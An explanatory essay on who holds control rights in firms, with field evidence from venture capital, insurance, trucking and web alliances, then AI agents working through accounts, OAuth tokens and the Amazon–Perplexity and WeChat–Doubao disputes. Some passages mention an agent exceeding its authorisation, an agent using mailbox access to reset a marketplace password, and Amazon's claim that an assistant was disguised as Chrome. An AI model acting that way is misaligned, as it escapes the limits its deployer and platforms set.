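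If the investor always has control, he expects an average of 90. But in a good market he cuts costs to gain 10 and destroys benefits worth 30, and the manager has no money to pay him to stop. If the manager always has control, the investor must pay her at least 30 to close the business in a bad market. That leaves him no more than 40, so he expects at most 70 on average and won't fund the project if it costs 80.

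If instead she has control in a good market and he has it in a bad one, he expects 85, which covers the cost, and the business follows the better plan in both cases. If the project cost 65, he might fund it even if she always had control, but at 88 he would fund it only if he always had control.

Hart's general principle is that the manager should have control when her private benefits are important relative to profits, and the investor should have it when profits are more important. If profits vary more than private benefits, this usually means that the investor should take over in bad times. Unlike a lender, he doesn't have to wait for the manager to miss a payment.

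### Evidence from venture capital

Investors in young companies sign contracts like this. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999, using contracts supplied by 14 venture capital firms.

In one contract, the investors gained voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fell below an agreed figure. In another, they gained three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold. A third gave them a majority of the board if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months.

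Voting control could switch in 18 per cent of all the investments and in 25 per cent of those that were a company's first round of venture capital. In 18 per cent, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. Control could also move away from investors, as about 95 per cent of the contracts required them to give up their special rights if the company went public on good enough terms. Typically the share price had to be at least three times what the investors had paid.

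The contracts also separated income from control. The investors typically had about half of the claims on a company's value but a board majority in only 25 per cent of cases, while founders had a majority in 14 per cent. In the other 61 per cent neither side did, so outside directors chosen by both could cast the deciding votes.

Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors were almost 30 per cent more likely to have full voting control if the company had no revenue yet, and 20 per cent less likely if its founder had succeeded before. They consider these results broadly consistent with Aghion and Bolton's model, because disagreements over whether to replace the manager or close the business are more likely when its prospects are uncertain.

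Kaplan and Stromberg's sample was not random, because they got the contracts from firms they already had a relationship with, and these were probably better than average. The contracts are still useful evidence of what experienced investors agree to, but they aren't evidence of whether companies did better because control could shift. Most of the contracts also had no provision for voting control to switch. Where control does switch, the parties need a trigger they can prove in court, such as reported earnings, even though they can't list the decisions the new controller will have to make.

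### Dividing decisions between a person and an AI system

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a business that can let either a worker or an AI system make the final decision. Its examples are a partly self-driving lorry and a system that helps a manager choose among job applicants. The lorry's driver may want to detour for lunch with a friend, but may also handle unusual roadworks better than the AI.

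In this model, E is the chance that the AI knows the best option for the business. The AI needs no effort to find that option and recommends it whenever it knows it. The worker chooses his effort by the same two conditions as the mine manager. If the AI makes the final decision, he works until (1 − E)b = g′(e). If he makes the decision, he works until (1 − βE)b = g′(e), so he makes more effort unless β is 1. Athey and colleagues warn that the worker may fall "asleep at the wheel" if the AI makes the decision.

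The earlier figures, with α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 0.8 and B = 1, show how this can affect a business whose AI knows the best option half the time:

| Arrangement | Worker's effort | What the business expects |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| AI decides | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| Worker decides, with the AI's advice | 0.6 | 0.74 |

The same AI that improves results as an adviser makes them worse as the decision-maker. Its advantage grows as it gets better. Athey and colleagues show that the AI should always decide once E is at least α.

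They also find that a business may choose a less reliable AI so that the worker stays alert. It may also choose one whose recommendations the worker dislikes, because he will work harder to find an alternative. These results are theoretical and depend on how strongly people's effort responds to the AI, on which the paper has no data. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

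### When the subordinate is an AI agent

An AI agent that proposes travel bookings for a person to approve is in the same position as the mine's manager, and Aghion and Tirole's argument about information applies to it. A person who can't tell a good booking from a bad one will tend to approve what the agent proposes, so the agent has real authority, whether or not it has interests of its own.

The person's own effort also follows the original model. He checks until

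(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

where e is now the chance that the agent finds a good option and g(E) is the cost of his checking. Suppose α = 0.9, B = 0.8 and g(E) = E²/2. If the agent succeeds half the time, he learns enough to judge for himself in 44 per cent of cases. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, he does so in only 15 per cent. Control passes to the agent as it improves, without anyone deciding to transfer it. This is reasonable if α really is 0.9, but someone who checks so rarely has few chances to discover that it is lower.

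The condition for the subordinate's effort, (1 − E)b = g′(e), is harder to apply to an AI agent. In Aghion and Tirole's model, b includes perks, career prospects and the chance to gain skills, and g measures how much the subordinate dislikes the effort. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of either. It uses computing power, but the deployer or the model provider pays for that. So their model gives no reason to expect an AI agent to search less carefully because someone may overrule it.

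To justify leaving an agent unsupervised for the sake of its initiative, one therefore needs a further argument, such as evidence that its training makes it try less when it expects a person to reject its proposals. Without that evidence, the main drawbacks of oversight are the reviewer's time and the delay.

Other reasons for delegating also depend on what a subordinate wants. Aghion and Tirole note that an employee may accept lower pay in return for control over decisions she cares about, but an AI agent isn't paid. The mine's manager withheld information because she wanted her favourite seam. Before expecting an AI agent to do so for the same reason, one would have to show that it has an objective that sharing the information would endanger.

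Even if an agent has no private benefits, α may still be below 1. Athey and colleagues point out that it is hard to give an AI the correct objective, because someone has to define what the business wants in a form the AI can use. An AI travel agent told to minimise cost may book a flight that lands at three in the morning. An agent may also exceed its authorisation. A deployer can often guess how an employee's interests differ from the company's, because people tend to want money, status and an easier day. To learn how an agent's choices differ from what the company wants, the deployer has to check them on the kind of work the agent will do.

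## Field tests of the theory

Researchers can't observe the parties' disagreement payoffs when talks succeed, so they compare businesses that differ in some visible way, such as how much they depend on work that no contract can specify. They then check whether ownership differs as the theory predicts.

### Insurance agents and their client lists

Grossman and Hart made such a comparison themselves, using the American insurance industry. The only asset in question is the agent's client list, which either the agent or the insurance company may own.

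An agent who fits a policy carefully to a client and handles claims quickly makes the client more likely to renew. The company can't verify this work, so it rewards the agent later, with a low commission on the first sale and a generous one on each renewal. Suppose the work costs the agent $100 and each renewal pays him $25 more than it costs him to handle. He needs four renewals to break even. If the company raises its prices in his region after two, the client leaves and the agent is $50 short. No contract can specify every way a company might make its policies less attractive, but an agent who owns the client list can move the client to another company and keep earning.

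When the agent owns the client list, the company can't offer his clients a new product without his permission, and he may move them to a rival that pays him more. The company therefore has less reason to spend money on training agents or advertising for clients.

Grossman and Hart predict that insurance agents will own their client lists when renewal is uncertain and depends on the agents' work. Whole life insurance is sold as a long contract, because a client who fell ill after a short one might be unable to buy another. Clients seldom switch, and when they do, it isn't because the agent handled their claims badly. Companies should therefore own more of the lists in life insurance than in property-casualty insurance, which covers risks such as car accidents and fires and usually has shorter terms.

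Consistent with the theory, agents who owned their client list generated about 65 per cent of premiums in property-casualty insurance but only about 12 per cent in life insurance. A survey found a similar difference within life insurance: 46.2 per cent of agents said they frequently sold term insurance, which clients must renew every few years, through companies that leave the list with the agent, compared with 19.4 per cent for whole life insurance.

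The economist Howard Marvel had offered another explanation in 1982, that companies insist on exclusive agents to protect their advertising. A company's advertising brings clients to its agents, but an agent who deals with several companies could sell those clients a policy from a company that doesn't advertise and so can afford a higher commission. Marvel found that companies with exclusive agents do spend more on advertising.

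Grossman and Hart doubt that a client who wanted one company's policy would let an agent sell him another. If the advertisement only persuaded him that he needed insurance, an exclusive agent wouldn't protect the company, because the client could find a cheaper one in the Yellow Pages. They add that a company may advertise more just because it expects to sell more policies to each client it gains, and that Marvel doesn't explain the difference between life and property-casualty insurance. They accept that his argument may apply when a company advertises the quality of its agents.

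The two explanations overlap. The company may lose its investment in advertising if the agent can take the client elsewhere, and Grossman and Hart count that loss among the costs of agent ownership. The disagreement is mainly about whose investment explains the differences between products. Market shares can't settle this, because nobody measured how much renewals depended on the agents' work. Grossman and Hart inferred it from the type of policy.

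### Drivers who own their trucks

A better test is a change in what contracts can cover, such as the one on-board computers brought to American trucking in the late 1980s. In *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, Baker and Hubbard (2004) used this change to study why some drivers own their trucks while others drive a company's.

A driver may prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, which wears out the truck. Without a computer in the truck, the company knows little except whether he arrived on time. A driver who owns the truck bears the cost of the wear himself. But he also has the final say over which loads it carries, and contracts leave this open because dispatchers usually arrange the return load only when the truck is on the road. If he quits far from base, he can drive away in the truck, whereas a company driver has to find his own way home. The dispatcher therefore has less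 reason to search for a good return load when the driver owns the truck, and the two may waste time haggling over it.

Baker and Hubbard used government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The table gives the percentage whose drivers owned them.

| Usual distance from base | 1987 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4 | 4.5 |
| 50 to 200 miles | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Over 200 miles | 21.1 | 13.9 |
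| All trucks | 14.6 | 10.1 |

Driver ownership was most common on long trips, which give a driver more chances to speed and make up time. It was also more common with trailers that seldom had a return load to argue about, such as those for logs, grain or livestock. In 1987 drivers owned 28.6 per cent of the long-distance trucks that pulled such trailers and 20.8 per cent of other long-distance trucks.

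On-board computers record speed, acceleration and fuel use. Hardly any trucks had one in 1987, and about a fifth did in 1992. If a computer lets the company verify how a driver treats the truck, driver ownership loses its main advantage but keeps its drawbacks. Baker and Hubbard grouped the trucks by state, product, trailer and distance, and found that driver ownership fell most in the groups where computer adoption was greatest. They attribute a quarter to a half of the overall fall to the computers. The effect was weaker for trailers that seldom carry return loads, as expected if bargaining over those loads is the main drawback of driver ownership.

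Companies didn't adopt the computers at random, so something else might have caused both the adoption and the change in driver ownership. Baker and Hubbard compared each group with itself five years earlier, which removed the influence of any difference that stayed constant. They also used differences in adoption due to the type of cargo. For example, a firm that hauls petroleum may install a computer to satisfy its insurer, regardless of who owns the truck. This second method gave the higher estimate, but it relies on the assumption that driver ownership would otherwise have changed at the same rate for every type of cargo.

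Some of the results are weaker. For short trips the relationship was reversed, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks. There was no significant effect in a simpler statistical model that included every group. They respond that nearly half the groups had no driver-owned trucks in either year, so driver ownership could not fall in those groups.

They also looked for changes in driving. Among long-distance trucks, having a simple trip recorder was associated with an extra 0.29 miles per gallon if a company owned the truck and 0.13 if the driver did. The difference suggests that monitoring improved company drivers' habits, though it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. But on medium and long trips, company drivers without computers used no more fuel than owners without them, which does not fit the premise that owners drive more carefully. Companies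 may have put the computers in their worst drivers' trucks and left the better drivers unmonitored.

A column on VoxEU presents the study as an example of the property-rights theory. Once the computer has made careful driving contractible, only the trucking firm's contribution still depends on who owns the truck, so the firm should own it. This describes the dispatcher's role well, but the driver takes care of the truck because he has a claim on its future value, which is closer to residual income than to residual control. Baker and Hubbard explain that residual income and residual control go together because a company that controlled a truck without bearing the cost of wear would choose loads that are hard on the engine. Their account also includes the cost of haggling, which comes from Williamson's theory and is not in the 1986 model.

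### Waiting at the loading dock

A business with goods to move can use its own trucks or hire a trucking firm. Baker and Hubbard (2003), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, studied this choice with surveys from 1987, 1992 and 1997. One residual right at stake is the right to decide how long a truck waits to be loaded. A business can keep its own truck waiting but must negotiate to keep a hired one. Contracts often set a high penalty for delay whatever the circumstances, and the parties expect to renegotiate it when the truck has no better use at the time.

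A trucking firm that owns its trucks has a stronger incentive to find good loads for them than a broker would have if he were finding loads for a business's own trucks, because the firm keeps more of the gain. But when drivers also unload and sort goods, the work is better suited to a business's own trucks. It is hard to make these drivers divide their effort properly between driving and service, and their stops take an unpredictable amount of time, which makes the next load harder to arrange.

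Two types of on-board computer had opposite effects. The use of trip recorders, which only monitor the driver, was associated with a shift towards businesses using their own trucks. Where adoption of recorders was 20 percentage points higher, the share of trucks owned by the businesses using them rose by about 2 percentage points more. More advanced systems also let dispatchers locate trucks and send messages to drivers, which makes it easier to find loads. Replacing recorders with these systems in 20 per cent of trucks was associated with a shift of about 3 percentage points towards hired trucks.

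Better information moved ownership in different directions depending on which problem it solved. Monitoring had an effect mainly for goods that drivers can usefully handle, such as packaged food. For bulky goods and raw materials, which drivers seldom unload, Baker and Hubbard found no effect. They conclude that ownership depends on how firms design jobs as well as on incomplete contracts, an argument they take from Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. They tried to rule out other causes by using differences in adoption that came from geography and patterns of use, but the estimates were too imprecise to separate the effect of monitoring from that of communication.

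### Shoe shops and British factories

Under the property-rights theory, ownership should go to whichever side makes the more important investment, so it matters whose investment a study measures. Christopher Woodruff's 2002 study of the Mexican footwear industry found that manufacturers were less likely to own the shops that sold their shoes when fashions changed quickly. Fast-changing fashions make a shopkeeper's knowledge of what customers want especially valuable, and she has more reason to acquire it if she owns the shop. Transaction-cost theory would more naturally predict the opposite, because frequent changes mean frequent renegotiation. A simpler explanation is that shops selling fast-changing styles may do better with shoes from many manufacturers.

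In 2010 Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Rachel Griffith and Fabrizio Zilibotti published a broader comparison using data on individual British manufacturing plants. They used an industry's spending on technology as a proxy for the importance of its investments. A producer was more likely to own a supplier if the producer's industry spent heavily on technology, and less likely if the supplier's industry did. Both effects were stronger when the supplier's goods made up a large part of the producer's costs.

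The property-rights theory predicts these opposite effects, and a general tendency for high-technology firms to merge could not produce them. But an industry's research budget only indirectly measures what one firm invests in its relationship with another, because much research is useful to many customers and a contract can cover some of it.

### Servers, web addresses and customer data

Internet alliances of the 1990s are the closest historical case to the accounts that AI agents use. A portal such as Yahoo or Lycos offered search, news and links to other services. It often lacked the time or skill to build a new feature, so it formed an alliance with a firm that could supply one and wanted the portal's visitors.

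In 1998, for example, Autoweb, a site for researching and buying cars, signed a 13-month agreement with Yahoo. The contract specified where Autoweb's links would appear on Yahoo and barred Autoweb from linking to Yahoo's competitors on its own front page. It left Yahoo solely responsible for how the links looked.

Elfenbein and Lerner (2003) examined, among other things, who owned the servers, web addresses and customer data in more than 100 alliances formed between 1995 and 1999. Goldman and Lee explain in *Understanding Internet Co-Branding Agreements* that partners could create a separate web address for a joint site, and one partner would direct its users there. How they tracked those users could affect how they split the revenue and what rights each had to use the data. If the alliance ended, whoever owned the address could keep the visitors who returned to it. Whoever owned the customer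 data could go on selling to those customers, as an insurance agent can when he owns his client list.

Elfenbein and Lerner concluded that the division of ownership and control was consistent with the theory of incomplete contracts. They also found support for an extension by Aghion and Tirole, in which the party that should own an asset may not get it if that party is short of capital and has little bargaining power. For example, a new internet company might have been unable to pay for a web address that it should have owned.

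This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a portal may have owned the customer data either because its investment mattered more or because its partner needed visitors too badly to refuse. In *Links and Hyperlinks*, an earlier version of the study, Elfenbein and Lerner (2001) report that ownership and control followed different patterns and that the contracts varied in completeness in ways the theory had not led them to expect. The sample also came largely from contracts important enough that listed companies had to disclose them, so minor alliances are probably missing.

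Some alliance contracts, like venture capital contracts, gave a party extra control if results reached or missed an agreed level. Elfenbein and Lerner (2003), in *Designing Alliance Contracts*, found that partners in younger parts of the industry used more of these provisions. They connect this with Wouter Dessein's theory that a good firm is willing to promise its partner control if results are poor because it expects good results, so the promise signals its quality. Control rights may then serve a purpose other than protecting investment.

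*Exclusivity, contingent control rights, and the design of internet portal alliances* (Elfenbein and Lerner, 2012) found that the more a contract restricted one party from dealing with others, the more likely the other party was to receive contingent control rights. This held whether the restricted party was the portal or its partner.

### Evidence for a neighbouring theory

Most field studies of integration test transaction-cost theory, typically by checking whether firms are more likely to merge when they depend more on each other. In the 1980s, for example, Paul Joskow found that power plants built beside coal mines tended to own the mine or sign very long contracts with it.

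Michael Whinston argued in 2003 that results like this support transaction-cost theory but do little to test the property-rights theory. The important quantity in transaction-cost theory is how much the parties could fight over, while in the property-rights theory it is how much a change of owner would alter each party's return on a little more investment. The two can differ widely, as they did for the boiler that worked equally well with either kind of coal. If greater dependence makes both sides' investments more sensitive to ownership, the property-rights theory may favour the plant as owner, the mine, or neither.

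A finding that mergers increase with mutual dependence is therefore compatible with the property-rights theory, but so is the opposite finding. In trucking, for example, trailers for logs or livestock are more specialised than ordinary ones, so a crude version of transaction-cost theory would predict that companies own a larger share of the trucks that pull them. Baker and Hubbard point out that drivers owned a larger share instead. They add that the prediction might hold if it distinguished between equipment that suits only one use and equipment that suits only one user. A log trailer may be useless for anything but logs and still have many possible customers.

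Francine Lafontaine and Margaret Slade reviewed the evidence on integration in 2007 and found broad support for transaction-cost theory but far fewer tests of the property-rights theory. One reason is that testing the property-rights theory requires data that are harder to observe. Researchers testing transaction-cost theory can often use visible facts, such as whether a plant is next to a mine. To test the property-rights theory, they need to know what additional effort by the mine manager would earn under a different owner, which they can seldom observe.

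### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have argued for decades over the full merger of General Motors and Fisher Body in 1926. In 1919 General Motors had agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at a price based on Fisher's costs. According to Klein and colleagues, demand for closed bodies then rose so much that the price became far too favourable to Fisher, which also refused to build its plants beside those of General Motors. They argued that the merger solved this hold-up problem.

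In 2000 several historical studies, including one by Coase, rejected that account. General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919, and the critics found that Fisher did build plants close to General Motors. They attributed the merger to other motives, such as coordinating production and keeping the Fisher brothers, who ran the company. Benjamin Klein, who co-wrote the 1978 paper, has continued to defend the hold-up explanation but has revised parts of it.

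The dispute matters less for the property-rights theory than its fame suggests, because even if Fisher did hold up General Motors, testing the theory would also require evidence of how the merger changed what each side invested. Robert Freeland, one of the critics, argued that General Motors became more vulnerable after the merger because it depended on the brothers' skills. If so, its position was similar to that of the client who bought his lawyer's firm, since buying a firm does not give the buyer ownership of people's skills.

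### Predictions tested directly, and those still untested

The trucking studies come closest to a direct test of the claim that ownership depends on what contracts can cover, because what contracts could cover changed during the period studied. The claim that ownership should go to the party with the more important investment has been harder to test. The evidence from insurance, footwear, British manufacturing and the portals mostly fits it, but each study used a proxy for the importance of an investment, such as the type of product.

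The studies provide much less evidence on how ownership leads to results. Only the fuel figures measure anyone's conduct, and they show no clear advantage for drivers who own their trucks. None of the studies tests whether an owner of both firms invests too much, or whether a second veto discourages everyone else. They also don't establish whether an alternative pays during talks or only after talks end, a difference that de Meza and Lockwood showed can reverse the best choice of owner.

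Hart and Moore themselves came to doubt that non-contractible investments alone determine how firms organise themselves, though they still call them important in the passage that VoxEU quotes. Evidence from trucking partly supports this doubt, since haggling over return loads and the design of drivers' jobs both seem to affect who owns the truck.

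## Accounts and credentials used by AI agents

In the internet alliances of the 1990s, whoever owned a joint site's web address could keep its visitors after the partners split up. Similarly, a business that lets an AI agent work through its online accounts depends on who can shut the agent out and who keeps the accounts' contents.

Suppose a small retailer sells kitchenware online and uses an AI agent to answer customers, update listings, reorder stock and keep its website working. The retailer gives the agent access to the shop's email, its seller account on a large marketplace, a payment card and the cloud server that runs the website. The retailer is the deployer. It buys the agent from an agent provider, a company that builds agents and may rent the underlying model from someone else. The marketplace and the email service are platforms.

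The main question for the card and the server is how much the agent may use, while for the two accounts it is who can give the agent access and what it can do there.

### Powers over the two accounts

Terms differ from one service to another, but a typical arrangement would look like this:

| Power | Email account | Marketplace account |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent in | Retailer, if the email service accepts outside software | Retailer, if the marketplace accepts agents |
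| Narrow what it can do | Retailer, using the permissions the service offers | Retailer, using the permissions the marketplace offers |
| Revoke its access | Retailer or email service | Retailer or marketplace |
| Change the recovery details | Retailer, after the service's checks | Retailer, after the marketplace's checks |
| Close the account | Retailer or email service | Retailer or marketplace |

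The retailer can leave the email service much more easily than the marketplace, although its formal position is the same with both. Its email address uses a domain name registered to the retailer. If the email service closes the account, the retailer can direct its mail to another service and lose only the old messages it hasn't copied. Its reviews and sales record exist only on the marketplace, so its disagreement payoff there is much worse.

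When someone forgets a password, a service typically sends a reset link to the account's recovery address, so anyone who can read mail at that address can take over the account. If the marketplace account's recovery address is the shop's ordinary mailbox, an agent that can read all the shop's mail may be able to reset the marketplace password, even if the retailer has limited the agent's access to the marketplace. A second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, would prevent this, as would a separate recovery mailbox that the agent can't open.

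### What a token conveys

The retailer could simply give the agent its marketplace password. But a password lets its holder do nearly everything the account holder can do, which may include changing the password. A token with listed permissions is safer. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for this purpose, the retailer would issue one as follows:

1. The agent provider registers its software with the marketplace.
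2. The agent sends the retailer to the marketplace's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as reading orders and editing listings.
3. The retailer logs in and approves the list. The agent never sees the password.
4. The marketplace issues a token, and the agent attaches it to every later request.
5. The marketplace refuses any request that the permissions don't cover. It can cancel the token, and so can the retailer.

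Each permission is a specific right, though it may leave the agent a lot of discretion. For example, an agent that may edit listings can halve every price in the shop. Like Hart's buyer who may order any quantity, the agent makes an important decision under a right that someone has explicitly granted.

Suppose the marketplace introduces live video sales. The agent's token doesn't include permission for them, so the agent can't start one. The retailer decides whether the shop takes part, but the marketplace decides whether software may run a sale at all, because it writes the list of permissions the retailer chooses from. Residual control is therefore split between the account holder and the platform, and the token gives the agent none.

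This also means the retailer can't always grant as little access as it would like. If the marketplace has a single permission for editing listings, the retailer can't let the agent correct descriptions without also letting it change prices. An extension to OAuth published in 2023 allows much more specific requests, such as one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee, but it helps only if the platform supports it.

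Many agents work without tokens, by reading the screen of a browser or phone on which the user has already logged in and clicking or tapping as the user would. The platform then has no list of permissions to check, so the agent can do almost anything its user could, subject to its instructions and any limits its provider has built in. The user no longer needs the platform to offer a suitable permission, but loses the limits the platform would have enforced.

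### Whether an account holder may use an agent

Most account terms were written for people who operate their own accounts. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether an account holder may let software operate the account instead. They treat this decision as a residual control right, separate from ownership of the platform's servers or of the account.

They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges the account holder already has. The right has four limits. The account holder must be able to revoke it. The agent acts in the account holder's name and does not become a new account holder. The agent can do only what the account already allows and the account holder has authorised. The right covers only use of the account, so it creates no claim to extract data, defeat security checks or demand a new technical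 interface.

A delegation right would let the retailer use an agent to change its own prices, because it is already allowed to change them by hand. The agent would not be allowed to read other sellers' sales records, because the retailer isn't allowed to read them itself.

Zhang and Xu model a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which makes an investment that no contract covers. The user works out instructions and monitors the agent, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform spends money on things like fraud prevention. The three then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds on joining the others, taken over every order in which the three could join.

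Under platform control, the platform may refuse any agent. Under user control, the account holder has a protected right to use one. Under certified delegation, the platform must accept any agent that meets a set standard but may refuse others. The paper is a preprint and describes its simulations of these regimes as illustrative, so they don't estimate what would happen in an actual dispute.

### How a veto discourages the agent's builder

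Suppose automated use of the marketplace account is worth 120 to the retailer, the agent provider and the marketplace together. Suppose also that no party can earn anything alone, and that the marketplace can't earn anything with just one of the others. If the marketplace has a veto, all three parties are needed and each gets 40.

If the retailer and the provider can secure 90 without the marketplace's consent, the marketplace adds only 30 when it arrives last. It arrives last in two of the six orders of arrival and adds nothing in the other four, so its share, the average over all six, is 10. The retailer and the provider split the remaining 110.

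| Arrangement | Retailer | Agent provider | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace has a veto | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Retailer and provider can secure 90 without it | 55 | 55 | 10 |

If adapting the agent to the marketplace costs the provider 50, the provider will do it only in the second case. Under the veto it would receive 40 and lose 10, even though the work produces 120. More generally, the provider receives 40 plus a sixth of what it and the retailer can secure without the marketplace, so it gains from adapting the agent only if the two can secure more than 60 that way.

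The provider's share also depends on what the other pairs can secure. If the retailer and the marketplace could secure 30 by running the account by hand, the provider's share would fall to 30 under the veto and 45 without it, and it would build nothing in either case. A legal right to use agents therefore does little to encourage a provider to build them if people manage well enough without them.

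User control looks better here partly because the platform has no investment to make. In Zhang and Xu's equations, the platform's investment doesn't affect the fallback, which is what the user and provider can secure without the platform's cooperation. That assumption is hard to accept for an agent that works inside the platform's own service. Suppose better fraud prevention would raise the joint value from 90 to 120 and the fallback from 60 to 90. If the marketplace had a veto, its share would rise from 30 to 40. Under user control, its share would stay at 10, so it would have no reason to pay for the improvement.

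An agent may also harm people outside the bargain, for example by committing fraud or leaking private messages. Zhang and Xu deduct this harm from the joint value, so the provider gains only a third of any reduction in the harm. If safety work cost 20 and prevented harm of 45, the provider would gain only 15 and wouldn't do the work.

Zhang and Xu present this as the main weakness of user control, but their equations don't show that user control is riskier than a veto. The provider gets the same third under both regimes and invests at least as much under user control, and harm falls as investment rises. This result follows from using one number for both the agent's skill and its safety, a simplification they acknowledge. In practice, a provider may improve one and neglect the other, and then the platform's right to refuse could be quite valuable.

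### Who decides whether an agent qualifies

Certified delegation is meant to keep the provider's incentive while letting the platform refuse unsafe agents. Zhang and Xu would require explicit authorisation from the user, access that the user can revoke, auditable records, limits on request rates, and no more use of data than the task needs. An agent that met these conditions would have the same bargaining position as under user control, but the platform could veto one that did not.

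In the example, the provider gets 55 with protected access and spends 50 on the agent, so it will pay at most 5 for certification. A standard that costs 8 to meet would stop it from building the agent. If the marketplace could write the standard, or decide which agents met it, it could get its veto back by making certification expensive.

The standard would itself be an incomplete contract, because nobody can list in advance every kind of harm an agent might do. Somebody will have to decide whether a certified agent may keep doing something the standard does not cover. Whoever makes that decision holds part of the residual control, even an independent certifier with no stake in the account.

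### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Amazon said that Perplexity had covertly entered private customer accounts, created security risks and ignored repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. It also claimed that Perplexity had agreed to pause the feature and then restored it with the assistant disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

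Perplexity argued that users are entitled to choose their own AI, and that Amazon really wanted to protect its advertising, which an agent does not view. Both accounts of Amazon's motives could be true. Zhang and Xu point out that the same technical restriction can both protect a platform's users and keep out a competitor.

The case has depended mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even if users willingly gave that company their credentials. No court had applied the rule to AI agents before this case, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon.

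The Ninth Circuit overturned that ban on 4 August. The court noted that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026), but held that it was the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person". The court also said that a ban would impair consumer choice.

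McCarthy stresses that the decision is narrow. It covers only the anti-hacking law and a similar California law, and leaves open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling in the same post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users.

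Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now says that Perplexity's own servers contradict what the company told the appeals court. In early December the judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

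The August ruling did not create a delegation right, because it does not oblige Amazon to let an agent in. Constantin reports that Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI, from its store. In the worked example, the provider needed a fallback worth more than 60. If the retailer's agent works only until the marketplace finds a way to block it, the fallback may be worth less than that, even when using the agent is legal.

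A seller also has more at stake than a shopper. Someone who loses an Amazon account for using a forbidden agent can shop elsewhere, but the kitchenware retailer would lose its reviews and sales record. The marketplace may therefore be able to enforce its terms by threatening to close the account, without suing.

### WeChat and Doubao

In December 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance and the phone brand Nubia introduced a phone with an assistant based on ByteDance's AI model, Doubao. The assistant works at the operating-system level and can read the screen and tap other companies' apps. Users soon reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, closed unexpectedly when the assistant operated it. A WeChat representative said the company had taken no specific action and that existing security controls might have been responsible, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of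 Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

*Chiếc điện thoại phơi bày hệ sinh thái phức tạp*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, reports that banking apps refused transactions until users turned off ByteDance's assistant. According to the article, ByteDance says that the assistant acts only with the user's explicit consent and pauses for passwords and payments, and that the company does not train its models on the data. *Fragmented apps, devices hinder agentic AI development in China*, The Sentinel's summary of a Lawfare report, says that WeChat, Taobao and Alipay blocked the assistant amid fears of fraud and data exposure.

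Third-party privacy is a more serious problem here than in the Amazon case. A shopping account contains mostly its owner's orders, while a WeChat account also contains what friends, relatives and colleagues have written, and none of them agreed to let an assistant read it. Zhang and Xu add that recipients may no longer know whether a person meant a message or a machine wrote it. For these reasons, they think the case for platform control is stronger in a closed social network than in a shop.

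By mid-October 2026, companies had refused to let the assistant operate 151 of their apps. Yicai Global counts 65 affiliated with Tencent, including WeChat, and 23 with Alibaba. The list gives no reasons and can support either side's explanation. It includes rival AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi, whose developers might not want ByteDance between them and their users. But it also includes apps from two large banks and the three biggest telecom operators, which are more likely to be concerned about security.

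### How a platform recognises an agent

ByteDance's team has responded with a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. According to Yicai Global, the protocol lets an app's developer state which pages an agent may operate and which actions it may take there. After a 30-day public consultation, the team said it would gradually extend the assistant to more apps but would not operate any whose developer had explicitly refused.

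The important provision in ByteDance's protocol covers developers who don't respond. The assistant may eventually operate an app whose developer has never replied, although the developer can prevent this by refusing. An OAuth token, by contrast, works only if the platform has chosen to issue it, so an agent gets no token from a platform that doesn't respond. WeChat has refused ByteDance's assistant, so the platform still controls access for WeChat users.

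OAuth and related standards have shown that delegation can be narrow and easy to revoke. As Zhang and Xu observe, these standards do not settle whether a platform must accept an agent that its user has authorised. This is partly a problem of identity. An OAuth token identifies the registered software and the account it is acting for, but an agent that works through the user's browser may look like the user. Amazon made this complaint about Comet's assistant, which it said passed as Chrome.

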